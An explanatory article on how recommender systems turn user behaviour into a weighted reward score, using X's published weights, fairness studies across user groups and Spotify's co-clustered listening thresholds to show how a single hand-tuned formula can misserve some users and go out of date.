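# Why one reward function fails some users of a recommender system, and why hand-tuned rewards go out of date

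## How a recommender turns behaviour into a reward

A recommender system is software that chooses which items, such as posts, songs, videos, products or job adverts, a user sees and in what order. There are usually far too many for anyone to look through. In 2023, Twitter (now X) described a system that cut roughly 500 million posts a day down to the handful on one person's screen. The software ranks items by giving each one a number. Nobody can observe how much a user would value an item, so companies compute the number from what users do, such as clicking, commenting or watching to the end, and decide how much each action should count. A recommender's reward is the number that engineers build it to make as large as possible.

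Most companies use one reward formula for all users and set many of its numbers by hand. One user may comment out of delight and another out of annoyance, so the same formula can serve some people well and others badly. It can also go out of date as the users, the app and the people who make the content change.

### Signals in place of satisfaction

A recommender can ask users directly what they think through star ratings, but few people rate much, while every visit produces a record of clicks and views. Milli, Pierson and Garg (2023), in *Choosing the Right Weights*, give the example of Netflix, which came to rely more on viewing and less on ratings because viewing data was much more plentiful. A recorded behaviour that a recommender treats as evidence of satisfaction is called a signal.

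Some behaviours are better evidence than others of what a user values. People click on good and bad items alike, but they tend to press "like" only on items they value. Milli and colleagues call this property value-faithfulness. For any two items, they define it as how much more strongly a behaviour is associated with the item the user would value more on reflection than with the other item. Suppose, with invented figures, that a reader clicks on 30% of the articles she would value and 25% of those she would not, a gap of 5 percentage points. She presses "like" on 10% of the articles she would value and 1% of the others, a gap of 9 points. The like is better evidence, but it is also rarer, and a model with few examples to learn from makes noisier predictions.

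### From predictions to a ranked list

*From Models to Systems* (Hsu, DiCiccio and colleagues, 2024) describes a design that Meta, LinkedIn, Microsoft, X, Snapchat, Pinterest and Spotify all appear to use in some form, judging by the companies' own accounts. A fast, rough retrieval step first cuts millions of items to hundreds or thousands. A set of models then scores each remaining item, with each model estimating the probability of one signal, such as the user clicking on the item or sharing it. Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system* lists one such prediction, the likelihood that a user will skip a video channel, whose inputs include how often the user watched a video for a certain length of time in the past week.

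The last step turns the predictions into one number. In the notation of Jeunen, Mandav and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate Policy Learning*, the score of item *i* for user *u* is

score(u, i) = a₁·f₁(u, i) + a₂·f₂(u, i) + … + a_d·f_d(u, i)

This weighted sum is the scoring formula. Each *f* is the prediction for one signal, and each *a* is a weight that sets how much that signal counts. The software sorts the items by score and shows the top of the list. The formula in a leaked TikTok document that Milli and colleagues reproduce has four terms: the probabilities of a like, a comment and a play, and the expected playing time.

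The score is a forecast of the reward from showing a user a post. If the user likes the post and replies to it, the reward is the weight of a like plus the weight of a reply. Nobody knows beforehand what the user will do, so the formula multiplies each action's weight by its probability and adds the results. If the probabilities are right, this gives the average reward over many such showings. Multiplying every weight by the same positive number doesn't change the order of the list, so only the ratios between the weights matter.

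### The weights Twitter published in 2023

Twitter released the source code of its recommender on 31 March 2023. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm*, considered the scoring formula the most important thing revealed, since no major social platform had published one before. The formula was not in the code. Twitter changes the weights often, so it keeps them apart from the code, which changes less, and had to publish them separately. It had already updated that file once by the time Narayanan wrote. Three years later, *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) found that the same repository had some 615,000 lines of code but still lacked the weights, thresholds and experiment settings that drive most of what users see.

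The undated web tool *Engagement Weight Calculator* reproduces the 2023 weights. A like counted 0.5, a retweet 1, a reply 13.5, and a reply that the post's author then engaged with 75. Negative feedback, such as a click on "not interested", counted −74, and a report −369.

The table uses six of these weights to score two candidate posts for the same user. The probabilities are invented, and the sum leaves out the terms for clicks and video.

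| Predicted action | Weight | Holiday photo: chance | Holiday photo: points | Political quarrel: chance | Political quarrel: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 20% | 0.100 | 4% | 0.020 |
| Retweet | 1 | 2% | 0.020 | 2% | 0.020 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 1% | 0.135 | 6% | 0.810 |
| Reply the author engages with | 75 | 0.2% | 0.150 | 1.5% | 1.125 |
| Negative feedback | −74 | 0.1% | −0.074 | 1% | −0.740 |
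| Report | −369 | 0.01% | −0.037 | 0.05% | −0.185 |
| Score | | | 0.29 | | 1.05 |

The quarrel scores much higher than the photo because the two reply terms outweigh all the others, even though the user is five times as likely to like the photo and ten times as likely to click "not interested" on the quarrel. If the weight on author-engaged replies is lowered from 75 to 15 and the predicted probabilities stay the same, the photo ranks first, with a score of 0.17 to the quarrel's 0.15.

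The weights multiply predicted probabilities, not counts of past actions, so they don't mean that one report cancels 738 likes. According to the repository's documentation, quoted in the *Engagement Weight Calculator*, Twitter originally chose the weights so that each weighted probability would, on average, add a nearly equal amount to the score. Under that rule, a large weight only reflects that an action is rare. For example, if 5.4% of showings lead to a like and 0.2% to a reply (invented figures again), weights of 0.5 and 13.5 both contribute 0.027.

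According to the documentation, Twitter has since "periodically adjusted the weights to optimize for platform metrics". The 2023 weights therefore combined starting values based on frequencies with an unknown amount of later tuning towards goals that the quoted passage does not name. Nobody outside the company could tell from the weight of 75 how much of it reflected rarity and how much reflected a belief that conversations are good for users, or for Twitter.

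### What changed in X's 2026 code

In January 2026 X published a new system that runs on a transformer, the type of neural network behind large language models. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* reports that the transformer came from xAI's Grok-1 model. In the accompanying notes, xAI's *x algorithm*, the company says it has "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics". A hand-engineered feature is an input that a person devised and coded, such as a count of how often this user has liked this author's posts.

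That concerns only the prediction step, so it does not end hand-tuning. According to the same notes, the final score is still a weighted combination of predicted actions. The newsletter Machine Learning At Scale had assumed that the engineer-tuned sum was gone, but found it in the scoring file of a later version of the code, with 22 weighted actions.

X eventually published its production weights in a configuration file added on 13 August 2026, as Antipov (2026) reported in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*. Kumari notes in *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* that X held back the Grok-based systems that predict whether a post breaks its rules. In the published weights, a like still counted 0.5 and a repost 1, while Business Today's *X reveals what makes posts go viral* gives 5 for a reply and −234 for a report.

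The code walk-through *A Like Is Worth 0.5* counts about sixty predictions per post and shows that people chose much more than the weights. A reply to an original post counts 20 instead of 5 if the user and the post's author follow each other. After summing the weighted predictions, the software multiplies the score of an author's second post in the same feed by 0.625, the third by 0.4375, and posts from accounts the user does not follow by 0.75. A comment in the code repeats the old reasoning that rare actions need large weights because their small probabilities would otherwise not affect the score.

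In 2023 Narayanan was pleased that the formula appeared to contain no prediction of dwelling, which means pausing over a post while scrolling. He argued that rewarding it amplifies trashy content that people cannot help staring at. The August 2026 formula adds a weight of 0.004 for each predicted second of viewing, compared with 0.5 for a like. If the model's output is in plain seconds, an expected ten seconds of viewing adds 0.04 to the score, more than the 0.025 added by a 5% chance of a like.

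The published weights soon went out of date. Mick, a user who reads each release, tracked the weight on "not interested" in the thread *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*. It went from −43.2 in August to −47.52, −52.272, −53.07 and, by early December, −55.72. The first two steps are exactly 10% each and the last is almost exactly 5%, which looks more like hand-tuning than the output of an optimiser, though Mick does not report who or what chose them. Only the ratios between weights matter, and the weight on a like rose from 0.5 to 0.708 over the same period, so the penalty for "not interested" fell from 86 times the weight of a like to 79. Mick presents the latest change as a heavier penalty, which it was compared with the previous week.

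### How companies choose the weights

Engineers can test a prediction model on old data by hiding some past behaviour, having the model predict it, and counting the errors. They can't test a weight this way, because old data shows how users behaved under the old ranking, not how they would have behaved under a different one. Companies therefore have to try weights on live users, as Hsu and colleagues explain. They usually run an A/B test, which gives randomly chosen users a changed system and compares them with the rest. Milli and colleagues describe employees using A/B tests, user surveys and their own judgement to choose weights.

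Companies judge changes to the reward by a north star metric, a company-wide measure of success such as retention (whether users keep coming back), but this tends to be slow to measure in an A/B test. *Ranking by engagement* (2023) argues that platforms rank by predicted engagement because it raises retention. In experiments, users with engagement-ranked feeds consistently come back more over the long run than users with chronological ones. Engagement here is a proxy, a quantity that a company can measure quickly and uses in place of one it can't. In an example from Hsu and colleagues, a job site wants people to get hired but learns of this late, if at all, so its models predict views, clicks and applications instead. Retention is a stand-in too, since people can keep returning to a feed they don't think well of.

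Trial and error soon becomes impractical. Ten weights with three candidate values each give 59,049 combinations, and testing each one would take a separate group of users and several weeks. Bayesian optimisation reduces the number of experiments needed. It fits a statistical model to the results of the few settings engineers have tried, then uses the model to estimate how well each untried setting would perform and how uncertain that estimate is. The next experiment tests a setting that looks promising or is highly uncertain, and the cycle repeats. Hsu and colleagues name Meta and LinkedIn among the companies that use this method. It searches faster than a person, but people still choose the signals and decide what counts as a good result.

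Milli and colleagues prove that, in a simplified model with one user, two competing items and producers who do not try to game the ranking, the best weight on each signal is proportional to its value-faithfulness divided by the variance of its prediction error. Suppose likes have a faithfulness of 0.6 and a variance of 0.3, and clicks have a faithfulness of 0.2 and a variance of 0.05. The ratios are 2 and 4, so clicks should get twice the weight of likes, although likes are three times as faithful. They also used this method to design weights for Facebook from data on about 70 million shared web addresses. By their measure, these weights produced higher user value than weights that ignored the variance. The method requires knowing how faithful each signal is, which behaviour alone does not reveal.

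Other engineers treat recommendation as a series of decisions with consequences. A contextual bandit is an algorithm that receives a user's context (the time of day, the device, recent activity), picks one item, observes the reward, and learns from it. Because it observes a reward only for the item it picked, it has to try other items occasionally. Jeunen and colleagues use the same approach to choose a set of weights instead of an item, with the north star metric as the reward. They add that the best weights may well change over time.

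### When the prediction is right and the weight is wrong

A scoring formula can fail a user in two ways, and better models repair only one of them. Hsu and colleagues suppose that the true worth of an item to a user is itself a weighted sum, of what the user actually does (*y*) multiplied by weights that reflect what those actions mean for that user (*a\**). Subtract the score from this and the difference falls into two parts:

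true worth − score = Σ a\*ₖ·(yₖ − fₖ) + Σ (a\*ₖ − aₖ)·fₖ

The first sum is prediction error. It averages to zero if the models are calibrated, meaning that 6% of the posts they give a 6% chance of a reply do get one. The second sum contains the gap between the true weights and the ones in use, and better predictions don't change its size. Hsu and colleagues prove that calibrated models give the user the best available item when the weights are proportional to the true ones, but this guarantee doesn't hold when they aren't.

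The second failure, reward misspecification, is a mismatch between the reward and what it stands for, such that raising the reward can lower user satisfaction. In the example above, the model gave the political quarrel a 6% chance of a reply, which adds 0.81 to the score at a weight of 13.5. Suppose that forecast is perfect, but this user replies only to posts that irritate her and would rather not have seen them, so the true weight of a reply is −5. The term should then have been −0.30. More data will not correct the error in the weight, because the forecast is already accurate. A model that was better at finding posts that provoke her would serve her worse.

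## Why one formula can fit one group and fail another

A user who replies only to posts that irritate her matters little to a company unless many people who share some trait do the same, because the formula then applies the same wrong weight to all of them on every visit. A user group here means users who share a trait that bears on the reward, such as country, device, age, activity level or way of giving feedback. A shared formula can suit one group and fail another because groups can differ in what a signal means, how readily people give it, or what they want from the service.

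### Meaning, readiness and wants

The same behaviour can express opposite feelings. AIhub's *Learning personalized reward functions with Interaction-Grounded Learning (IGL)* (2023) gives the example of a dog that wags its tail because dinner is coming and a cat that wags its tail because it is angry about its food. Clicks are ambiguous too. *Personalized Reward Learning with Interaction-Grounded Learning (IGL)* (Maghakian, Panaganti and colleagues, 2022) cites a study of online news reading in which users clicked on articles they strongly disliked 15% of the time. According to *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025), users also now deliberately steer their feeds with behaviour that researchers once regarded as natural and unobtrusive. If someone opens a video only to get more like it, her click is poor evidence of whether she enjoyed that video.

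Users also differ in how readily they give feedback. Two people can enjoy a song equally although only one of them presses "like". Maghakian and colleagues also cite research that found men are more likely than women to leave dislikes on YouTube videos. That could mean that men dislike more videos, or only that they are more likely to press the button when they dislike one.

People also want different things from a service. Hsu and colleagues imagine a job site where one group prefers adverts for attractive-sounding jobs and another prefers jobs that fit their background. A click should then count more for the first group, and an application more for the second. Some preferences don't show up in either signal, such as a job seeker's agreement with an employer's mission. If one group cares much more about this than another, no set of weights on clicks and applications will capture the difference.

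Groups can differ in what a signal means or in what they want. Both differences change the signal's true weight, so they look alike in the scoring formula, but they need different fixes. If one group's comments are mostly complaints, software that analyses the text could separate complaints from praise, replacing one ambiguous signal with two clear ones. Analysing clicks more closely would not help the job seeker who wants a good fit, because the company already knows what his clicks mean but gives them too much weight.

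### Two groups and two items

Suppose that a service uses only likes and comments and has two items to choose between. Item 1 has a 15% chance of a like and a 10% chance of a comment. For item 2 the chances are 20% and 2%. They are the same in both groups, and the prediction models get them exactly right. A like is worth 1 to everybody. A comment is worth 0.8 in group A and −0.4 in group B, where most comments are complaints. (All these figures are invented.)

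If *w* is the weight on a comment, item 1 scores 0.15 + 0.10*w* and item 2 scores 0.20 + 0.02*w*. Item 1 ranks first when 0.08*w* is more than 0.05, or *w* is above 0.625. At A's true weight of 0.8, item 1 is worth 0.23 and item 2 is worth 0.216, so A should get item 1. At B's true weight of −0.4, the values are 0.11 and 0.192, so B should get item 2.

The company uses one formula for everyone, and 90% of its traffic comes from group A. Averaged over all users, a comment is worth 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × (−0.4) = 0.68. This is above 0.625, so both groups get item 1. The table compares the result with a formula that ignores comments and with separate weights for each group.

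| Weight on a comment | Item shown | Value to A | Value to B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 for everyone | 2 | 0.216 | 0.192 | 0.2136 |
| 0.68 for everyone | 1 | 0.230 | 0.110 | 0.2180 |
| 0.8 for A, −0.4 for B | 1 for A, 2 for B | 0.230 | 0.192 | 0.2262 |

If the company runs an A/B test of the 0.68 weight against a weight of zero, and can somehow measure value directly, it finds an average gain of 0.0044 per impression (one showing of one item) and adopts the new weight. Group A gains 0.014 per impression, about 6%, while group B loses 0.082, or 43%. No other single weight gives a higher average, so B's loss is not the result of a miscalculation. A modest change in the user mix can reverse the ranking for everyone. If A made up 85% of the traffic, the pooled weight would be 0.62 and both groups would get item 2.

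Splitting the test results by group would reveal B's loss only if the company knew who belonged to B and measured something other than likes and comments, such as survey answers or how often people return. Accounts don't record whether someone comments mostly to complain. In the test, comments rise from 2% to 10% of impressions in both groups and likes fall from 20% to 15% in both, so B's results look exactly like A's. Shortage of data would not be much of an obstacle. An estimate from a tenth of the users is roughly three times as uncertain as one from all of them, but B's loss is nearly 19 times the average gain.

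Reluctance to give signals causes trouble when it affects one signal more than another. If a user gives every signal half as often as other people, all her predicted probabilities and scores halve, and the order of her list stays the same. But suppose that a comment is worth half a like for most people, and the formula gives comments a weight of 0.5. Of the same two items, item 2 then ranks first, with 0.21 to item 1's 0.20. Some users value both items just as much as everyone else but press "like" half as often. Their predicted chances of a like are 7.5% and 10%, so the formula gives item 1 a score of 0.125 and item 2 only 0.11. They get the wrong item because each of their likes should count for twice as much as it does in the formula. Fixed rules about how long someone must listen or view before it counts as satisfaction, like those Spotify and Pinterest have used, raise the same problem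 with time.

Users who comment less also have less influence on the weights a company sets. In the first example, both groups comment equally often. If members of B commented a third as often as members of A, they would write under 4% of all comments despite making up 10% of the traffic. A company that averaged the value of all comments would then set the weight at 0.76, which is further from B's true value than the weight in the first example.

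### Why personalised predictions do not remove the problem

An engineer might object that these systems are already personalised, because the models make separate predictions for each user. If B's members behave differently, their predictions and rankings will differ too.

The model's predictions differ between users, but they forecast what each user will do. Only the weight reflects what an action means, and all users share the same weight. Suppose the model learns from a B user's history that she is especially likely to argue under item 1, and raises her predicted chance of commenting from 10% to 15%. The item's score rises from 0.218 to 0.252, but its value to her falls from 0.11 to 0.09.

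The objection is partly right, because a formula usually has more than two terms. If B's members also click "not interested" on item 1, a model can predict that too, and a large negative weight can put item 2 first for them. If the penalty were as large relative to a like as Twitter's was in 2023, an extra 0.003% chance of the click would reverse the order, because the two scores are so close. This helps only people who use the button, so someone who complains in the comments instead will keep getting item 1. The objection would be stronger if one of the models predicted satisfaction itself, for example by predicting a user's answer to a survey question, but likes and comments don't measure satisfaction directly.

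### Weights as a source of unequal service

Research on fairness in recommenders has mostly examined prediction models one at a time, checking whether each is equally accurate for women and men, or for old and young people. Hsu and colleagues argue that checking models this way is not enough, and they break the difference in value that two groups get from a recommender into parts. Some of it arises because the groups contain different kinds of people. For example, a job site may recommend construction jobs well, and most construction workers are men. Another part remains between users in the two groups whose recorded features are identical, so the system cannot tell them apart.

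They prove an upper limit on this last part when everyone shares the same weights. In the notation used earlier, with *f* for a prediction, *y* for what the user does, *a* for the shared weight and *a\** for a group's true weight, the gap between groups A and B is at most the average of

Σ |a\*ₖ(A) − a\*ₖ(B)|·|yₖ − fₖ| + Σ |aₖ − a\*ₖ(A)|·fₖ + Σ |aₖ − a\*ₖ(B)|·fₖ

The first sum contains the prediction errors, which the usual fairness methods try to reduce. It also shows that a given error can do more harm when the groups' true weights are further apart. The other two sums are the weight errors described earlier, one for each group, and accurate models do not remove them.

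In the two-group example, the error in item 1's comment term is |0.68 − 0.8| × 0.10 = 0.012 for A and |0.68 + 0.4| × 0.10 = 0.108 for B. These add up to 0.12, the whole difference between A's 0.23 and B's 0.11. B's error is nine times A's because A has nine times the traffic and pulls the pooled weight towards its own. Moving the shared weight between −0.4 and 0.8 shifts error from one group to the other, but the sum stays at 0.12 as long as item 1 is on top. Once the weight falls below 0.625, item 2 takes over and the gap between the groups shrinks to 0.024, partly because A is worse off. Separate weights would give each group its better item and leave a gap of 0.038. A smaller gap is therefore not always better, even for B, the worse-off group, which gets 0.192 in both cases.

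Experiments by Hsu and colleagues show that accurate models combined with shared weights can serve a minority badly, but neither these experiments nor an upper limit can prove that a gap exists in any real system. Finding out how often this happens would require data about real groups. The researchers used film ratings from MovieLens, two shopping datasets and one synthetic dataset. In each, they put 80% of users in one group and 20% in the other, trained models that were about equally accurate for both, and then assigned the groups different true weights. In data from the clothing shop ModCloth, the weights that treated the groups most equally were at the opposite extreme from those with the highest average value. However, the researchers had reversed one of ModCloth's two signals because they thought the signals agreed more than was realistic. In the synthetic data, one choice of weights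 achieved both good average value and similar treatment of the two groups.

### What the studies of real users found

In the published data, groups of users differ most in how often they click. *The Impact of Demographics (Age and Gender) and Other User-Characteristics* (Beel, Langer and colleagues, 2013) covers 37,572 recommendations of research papers that 1,028 users of Docear, a program for researchers, received in spring 2013. Users aged 20 to 24 clicked on 2.73% of them, those aged 50 to 54 on 9.26%, and those aged 60 or over on 9.92%. Men and women hardly differed, at 6.88% and 6.67%. People who had opened the program on one to five days clicked on 5.62%, compared with 7.30% for 11 to 20 days and 4.92% for more than 100 days.

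The age groups were small. Going by the percentages in the paper, only about 17 people said they were 60 or over, and about 43 were aged 20 to 24. But the click rate rises fairly steadily across ten age bands, so one or two heavy clickers probably don't explain the pattern. The cause is much less clear. Older users may have found more of the papers useful, or they may have found as many useful as younger users did and opened more of them. Beel and colleagues recorded clicks but did not ask about satisfaction, so their data fit both explanations. If the second is right, a click from a 22-year-old is stronger evidence that a paper was useful, and a company that tunes its system to total clicks gives older users too much weight. If the 20-to-24 and 50-to-54 groups were shown equal numbers of recommendations, the older group would supply 77% of their combined clicks.

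A second line of research compares accuracy across groups of users. Researchers hide some of the songs or films that each user chose, have the software make recommendations from the rest, and measure how many of the hidden items it finds and how high it ranks them. Ekstrand and Pera did this in *The Demographics of Cool* (2017), using a million film ratings from 6,040 MovieLens users and listening records from about 359,000 users of the music site Last.fm. Several algorithms were moderately more accurate for the largest groups, and the overall average followed those groups most closely.

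Ekstrand and Pera also averaged within each group and then across groups, so that every group counted equally. In the two-group example, this turns the average gain of 0.0044 into a loss of 0.034.

They also found that one algorithm did better for some age groups when it used the number of times a user had played an artist, and better for others when it used only whether the user had played the artist at all. This bears more directly on the reward because the best way to count plays differed by age, although the differences were small. When they changed the test to offset the advantage of popular items, several of the smaller groups scored well above the larger ones, so which groups a recommender appears to favour can depend on how researchers test it.

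*All The Cool Kids, How Do They Fit In?* (Ekstrand, Tian and colleagues, 2018), a fuller study of two datasets, again found differences in accuracy between demographic groups, which matched group size in some cases but not in others. *Revisiting Popularity and Demographic Biases in Recommender Evaluation and Effectiveness* (Neophytou, Mitra and Stinson, 2022) repeated the work on Last.fm and MovieLens data with a different algorithm. Accuracy fell steadily with age and was lower for women than for men, though the gap between the sexes did not appear on every measure of accuracy. In the Last.fm data, accuracy was also higher for users from countries with many users, but it did not rise with a country's income per head.

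Neophytou and colleagues then trained a model to predict how accurate the recommendations would be for each user. The best predictor was usage, meaning the total number of plays or ratings, followed by how popular the user's choices were with other people. Age and sex were weaker predictors. Among Last.fm users, 24% of those aged 34 or over fell into the lowest of seven usage bands, compared with 11% of those aged 18 or under. Part of the age gap may therefore come from older people giving the software less data to learn from. Poor recommendations may also lead people to use a service less.

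A later study found that a minority group received more accurate recommendations than the majority. In *The Impact of Mainstream-Driven Algorithms on Recommendations for Children*, Ungruh, Bellogín and Pera (2025) trained several algorithms on three months of Last.fm listening by 18,065 users, including 1,215 children aged 12 to 16, and tested them on what the users played later. On a common accuracy score that runs from 0 to 1, one widely used algorithm reached 0.0269 for children, 0.0185 for the 17-to-29-year-olds who dominate the data, and 0.0174 for older adults. Ungruh and colleagues attribute this to children's liking for popular songs, which are easy to recommend. Evidently, belonging to a small group does not by itself make recommendations worse, and the effect depends on how the group's tastes relate to everyone else's.

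### Whether the reward is to blame

These studies show that recommenders work better for some users than others, but they give little reason to blame the reward. Neophytou and colleagues, for example, trained their algorithm on one kind of record at a time, plays or ratings, and ranked items by its predictions. They didn't use a weighted sum of likes, comments and viewing time, so no weight could have been wrong for women or older users. Accuracy was still unequal, so other causes can produce unequal accuracy on their own.

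Greenwood, Chiniah and Garg, in *User-item fairness tradeoffs in recommendations*, built a prototype recommender for scientific preprints and found that users with less training data received poor recommendations. Hsu and colleagues proved that a group can be disadvantaged at retrieval, the fast first filter that runs before any scoring. If that filter finds fewer good items for one group, even perfect predictions and weights in later steps cannot recover the items it missed.

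Maghakian and colleagues nevertheless see a link with the reward. They infer that the inequality arises from differences in how people interact with a recommender, because Neophytou and colleagues found that usage was the best predictor of accuracy. Maghakian and colleagues call this a hint, but AIhub presents it as an established fact, with unfairness having "its roots in user engagement styles". The evidence does not establish this, because usage in the original study was a count of plays or ratings, which measures how much people listened but not whether a play or a comment meant the same thing in different groups.

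The accuracy tests cannot show that the reward is sound either. They count a success whenever the algorithm finds a hidden item that the user chose, whatever she thought of it. If B's angry comments were the hidden data, an algorithm that found them all would get a perfect score. Neophytou and colleagues mention a related problem that earlier researchers found in web search. People who distrust a search engine use it only for very easy queries, which succeed, so the least satisfied users have the best measured results.

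The audits published in 2026 document more kinds of inequality but do not establish the cause. In *Gender Bias in YouTube Exposure*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran automated accounts with male-coded and female-coded profiles and found that YouTube recommended different political content to the two groups. This method can show what the site recommends, but it cannot measure user satisfaction because the accounts are bots. *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences* (2026) uses posts on X linked to the identities of YouGov survey respondents. These data are better suited to finding out whose posts a language model favours than whether readers like the result.

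*Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2026) points out that recommendations can look fair by sex alone and by age alone and still be extremely unfair for the two combined. If accuracy is 0.3 for young women and older men and 0.1 for young men and older women, with equal numbers in each group, the averages for women, men, the young and the old are all 0.2. A company that checked only those four averages would miss that half its users get recommendations a third as accurate as the other half's.

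To test the reward itself, a company would have to keep the prediction models and the retrieval step fixed, change only the weights, and measure each group's satisfaction separately, using something other than the signals in the formula. None of the studies above does this.

### The case against separate rewards

If one formula serves two groups badly, the company could write one for each, but splitting users into groups leaves less data for each. Ungruh and colleagues measured this effect by retraining their algorithms on the children's listening alone. The algorithm that had scored 0.0269 for children barely changed, scoring 0.0270. Another, which works from a graph of users and songs, fell from 0.0146 to 0.0026, a loss of more than four fifths. It had evidently been learning much about children's tastes from what adults played.

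That experiment split the data used for prediction, but a company can train its models on everybody and still give each group its own scoring formula. A weight is also much easier to estimate than a whole model of someone's taste. Consistent with this, the simplest method in the same study, which recommends the most popular songs to everyone, improved from 0.0061 to 0.0112 when Ungruh and colleagues restricted it to what was popular among children. In the two-group example, the company only needs to know that B's weight is below 0.625, not that it is −0.4. Real formulas are harder, because the threshold differs for every pair of items and there are many weights. X's formula weights 22 actions, so ten groups would need 220 weights, and somebody would have to keep them all up to date.

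The other objection is that group rewards stereotype people. Most comments in B are complaints, but some of B's members comment for the same reasons as people in A. Under B's formula, these members each get item 2 and lose 0.014 per impression. Using one formula for everyone also relies on an assumption, because it treats B's comments as if they meant nearly the same as A's. In this example, a typical member of B loses almost six times as much under the single formula as an untypical member loses under B's formula. If the groups were less distinct, the group formula could easily do more harm than the single one.

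A label alone can strongly affect what Google's language model Gemini recommends. *Uncertainty and Fairness Awareness in LLM-Based Recommendation Systems* (2026) compared Gemini's lists of 25 music or film recommendations when the prompt mentioned a trait, such as the user's religion, race or country, with its lists when the prompt mentioned none. How far the lists diverged depended on the trait, with the widest disparities by religion and continent for music, and by race and country for film. The study measured how similar the lists were, not whether anyone liked them, so some of the changes may have been good guesses. A user whose tastes do not match her label would have to correct the wrong guesses one by one.

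Companies also commonly keep one set of weights for a legal reason. Hsu and colleagues explain that varying the weights by demographic group raises concerns about disparate treatment, which means treating people differently on the basis of a trait such as sex or race. Hsu and colleagues look for better shared weights instead. Grouping users by how they give feedback would avoid asking their age or sex, though the groups might still overlap heavily with both. Maghakian and colleagues use no predefined groups and instead have software infer what each user's signals mean.

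## Time thresholds at Spotify and Pinterest

A company can also keep one scoring formula for everyone but vary what counts as a signal. Spotify and Pinterest both tried this with the time people spend listening or viewing, which needs a threshold to become a yes-or-no signal. Both companies began with one threshold for all users, then tried different thresholds for groups of users based on their behaviour. Spotify's researchers estimated the effect from old records. Pinterest tested its thresholds on live users, and the single threshold worked badly for one group.

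### Thirty seconds for every playlist

Spotify used a contextual bandit to choose what to put on the shelves (rows of playlists and other items) on its Home page. *Deriving User- and Content-specific Rewards for Contextual Bandits* (Dragone, Mehrotra and Lalmas, 2019) describes the bandit's reward as 1 if the user streamed the item for at least 30 seconds and 0 otherwise, so someone who gave up after 31 seconds counted the same as someone who listened for three hours.

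Kuldeep (2021), in *Spotify*, explains more of the reasoning in what appears to be a lightly edited conference talk by one of the researchers. They found that people streamed sleep playlists for much longer than playlists in general. Listeners who tend to play jazz also had a different pattern from listeners as a whole. Thirty seconds is a very low threshold for music that plays all night, though it may be sensible for a playlist that people sample briefly.

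The most precise remedy would be a separate threshold for each pair of user and playlist, but there is far too little data for that. The researchers' sample had about 800,000 users, 900,000 playlists and 8 million listening records, which cover only one in 90,000 possible pairs, or ten playlists per user. Kuldeep adds that so many thresholds would be noisy and hard to maintain.

The researchers settled on groups. To find them, they put streaming times in a large grid, with a row for each user and a column for each playlist. They then applied co-clustering, which sorts rows and columns at the same time to group similar times into blocks that differ from one another. The grid below, with invented times in minutes, is already sorted.

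| | Rain sounds | Slow piano | Chart hits | Gym mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 170 | 150 | 10 | 14 |
| Cem | 190 | 130 | 12 | 8 |
| Ben | 25 | 35 | 50 | 46 |
| Dua | 20 | 40 | 44 | 60 |

Ana and Cem fall into one group of users, Ben and Dua into another, and the playlists split into quiet and lively ones. Ana and Cem average 160 minutes on quiet playlists and 11 on lively ones, while Ben and Dua average 30 and 50. If these averages are the thresholds, 20 minutes of chart hits is a success for Ana and a failure for Ben, while 20 minutes of rain sounds is a failure for both. Under the 30-second rule, all of these are successes.

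Grouping only the users would miss this, because Ana's group listens longer than Ben's to quiet playlists but for less time to lively ones. Almost every cell in a real grid is empty, but grouping makes up for that by pooling records. With six groups of users and six of playlists, one of the sizes the researchers tried, each of the 36 blocks would hold over 200,000 records on average.

They tried three ways of turning a block's times into a reward. The simplest gives 1 for a stream longer than the block's average and 0 for a shorter one. The second gives 0, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, with cutoffs that depend on how widely the block's times vary. The third is a continuous score based on the stream's rank in its block, so a stream longer than 80% of those in the block earns 0.8. The researcher in Kuldeep's account had expected the finer scales to do better and was a little surprised that the simple average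 worked best. The finer scales seemed to add too much noise.

### An estimate from old data

Dragone and colleagues report that rewards based on co-clusters improved the expected stream rate by over 25% compared with the 30-second rule. According to Kuldeep, the evaluation was offline, so the researchers estimated from past records what would have happened under a different reward. No users received the changed recommendations.

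Such an estimate is possible because the bandit chose some items partly at random. Suppose it showed a certain playlist to a certain kind of user on 10% of visits, and a bandit with the new reward would show it on 40%. Each recorded visit on which the playlist appeared then counts four times, while visits with playlists that the new bandit would show less often count less than once. The estimate is the share of streams in this reweighted record. This method can't account for items that the old system never showed to these users, because the record has no such visits to reweight.

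Kuldeep says that estimates of this kind at Spotify correlate highly with A/B test results, and that the company uses them to decide which tests to run. A high correlation helps to pick the best of several candidates, but it doesn't mean that an estimated 25% gain will be a 25% gain in the app.

Part of the gain came from using a better threshold for everyone. A single threshold taken from the overall distribution of streaming times, with no grouping, beat the 30-second one. Grouping only the users and grouping only the playlists gave similar results, and grouping both did best. As a check, the researchers also assigned thresholds at random, and the co-clustered thresholds did better. That is decent evidence that the groups matter, but Kuldeep gives no figure for how much of the 25% they account for.

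A threshold based on a group's average listening time is low both for people who like short sessions and for people who leave because the music is wrong. Suppose Spotify serves one group badly, and its members give up on a playlist after two minutes on average. A disappointing three-minute stream then counts as a success, while a better-served group has to listen for longer before its streams count.

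Long streams are ambiguous too. Someone who falls asleep after ten minutes may leave the music on until morning, and the remaining hours are little evidence of how good the playlist was. Another listener who sets a sleep timer may enjoy the playlist just as much but produce a much shorter stream. Group thresholds correct for typical differences in listening time, but they still measure satisfaction by time.

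### What Spotify has published since

Two years later, Spotify (2021) described a much more ambitious aim for a system that uses reinforcement learning, in which software learns from the results of a sequence of choices instead of treating each one separately. The company said the reward was "our users' long-term satisfaction with Spotify", as opposed to "empty calories" that satisfy only in the moment. Long-term satisfaction is a goal, and the system still needs a proxy for it.

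A later system for the Home page went back to a simple reward. *Calibrated Recommendations with Contextual Bandits* (Feijer, Abdollahpouri and colleagues, 2025) describes a bandit that chooses the mix of music and podcasts on the page based on the time of day, the device, and the user's country, demographic details and listening history. Spotify had found that people's appetite for podcasts changes over the day and the week, so the average of a user's past listening was a poor predictor of what they wanted at a given moment.

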